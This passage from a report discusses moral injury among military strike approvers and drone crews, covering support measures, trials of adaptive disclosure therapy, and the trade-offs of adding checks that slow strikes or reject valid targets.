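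- a formal review after each strike, time to talk with colleagues, and enough sleep
- a trusted counsellor in the unit who has clearance to discuss the strikes
- regular time away from combat, because crews who go home every night can otherwise remain at war for years

Some crew members had killed so many people that they couldn't remember them all. The recommended minimum leave for recovering a sense of peacetime is about two weeks, with longer stand-downs for whole units. These recommendations come from long experience rather than a trial.

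The advice on information could weaken an approver's check. Blair and House say crews found a strike less traumatic when they knew more about a target who had committed atrocities. But knowing about the target's crimes may reassure them just as much when the man on the screen is not the target, as happened with Bennet Miller's team. Approvers should therefore also see the evidence against an identification, even if this makes the decision harder to live with.

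### Treating moral injury

Standard treatments for PTSD may be poorly suited to moral injury. Some have patients question whether they were to blame, which can help a soldier who blames himself for an ambush he couldn't have foreseen. But an approver who skipped a check may be right to blame herself. Williamson and colleagues add that treatments in which patients relive the event may worsen guilt and shame.

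In adaptive disclosure, a therapy for military trauma, a patient with moral injury imagines confessing to a compassionate person whose moral judgement he trusts, such as a grandparent. He then says aloud what that person would reply. The person may express disappointment but also urge him to make amends, perhaps by helping people in need.

*Adaptive disclosure, a combat-specific PTSD treatment, versus cognitive-processing therapy* (Litz, Rusowicz-Orazem and colleagues, 2021) compared the two treatments in marines and sailors. Adaptive disclosure did no worse than cognitive-processing therapy, an established PTSD treatment, on PTSD, depression or everyday functioning.

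A later version of adaptive disclosure added letter-writing, compassion meditation and a plan for repairing daily life. *A Controlled Trial of Adaptive Disclosure–Enhanced to Improve Functioning* (Litz, Yeterian and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 174 veterans to this version or to present-centred therapy, which deals with current problems and avoids discussing the trauma. All had PTSD related to moral injury or the loss of someone close to them. Among those assessed after treatment, 57% of the adaptive disclosure group had probably recovered their everyday functioning, compared with 36% of the present-centred therapy group. For PTSD symptoms, the figures were 15% and 3%.

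The advantage did not last through the follow-ups at three and six months. Only 84 of the 174 veterans completed the final assessment, and about four in ten did not finish all 12 therapy sessions. Litz also helped develop the therapy, so an independent trial would be valuable. The US Military Health System's *Adaptive Disclosure for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2026) concludes that the evidence is still insufficient to recommend for or against the therapy.

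The trial also excluded people who have moral injury but not PTSD, such as the legal adviser who can't forgive herself but has no nightmares. Other treatments have mostly been tested in small trials. *Restore and Rebuild*, a British online therapy that helps people reconnect with their values, reduced distress related to moral injury among 20 veterans. *Moral Injury, Chaplaincy and Mental Health Provider Approaches to Treatment*, a review of 35 studies, describes a group therapy for 33 veterans whose scores on a moral injury questionnaire improved but later worsened. Williamson and colleagues conclude that there is no gold-standard treatment.

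### Slower strikes, missed targets and people who should leave

Most of these checks would slow decisions down, and some would lead approvers to reject valid targets. If approvers reviewed 340 valid targets a day and wrongly rejected 1%, they would reject three or four. If they wrongly rejected targets as often as the team that became more willing to refuse after the scandal, they would reject about 54, some of which could be launchers later used to kill people.

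An organisation could require every check for planned targets and fewer in an emergency, since delay usually matters less for a building than for a launcher about to fire. Commanders in a hurry would then be tempted to declare more emergencies, much as Talon Anvil reportedly classed strikes as self-defence. Somebody outside the unit would therefore have to review how often they declared one.

Support for approvers can also keep them in work that harms them. If a counsellor helps an exhausted analyst get through another month, the organisation may avoid hiring a second analyst. Blair and House similarly warn that the Air Force shouldn't treat new crews as spare capacity for more missions, since it needs them to give others a rest. Approvers should be able to move to other work without losing rank or pay. Counsellors could report strain across a whole team, without naming anyone, to someone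 who can cut its workload.

Distress is sometimes a reasonable response to a bad process. Williamson and colleagues note that it can prompt people to do the right thing, such as speaking up when others mistreat a patient. If an approver sleeps badly because she has no time to check her targets, giving her fewer targets may help her more than therapy would.
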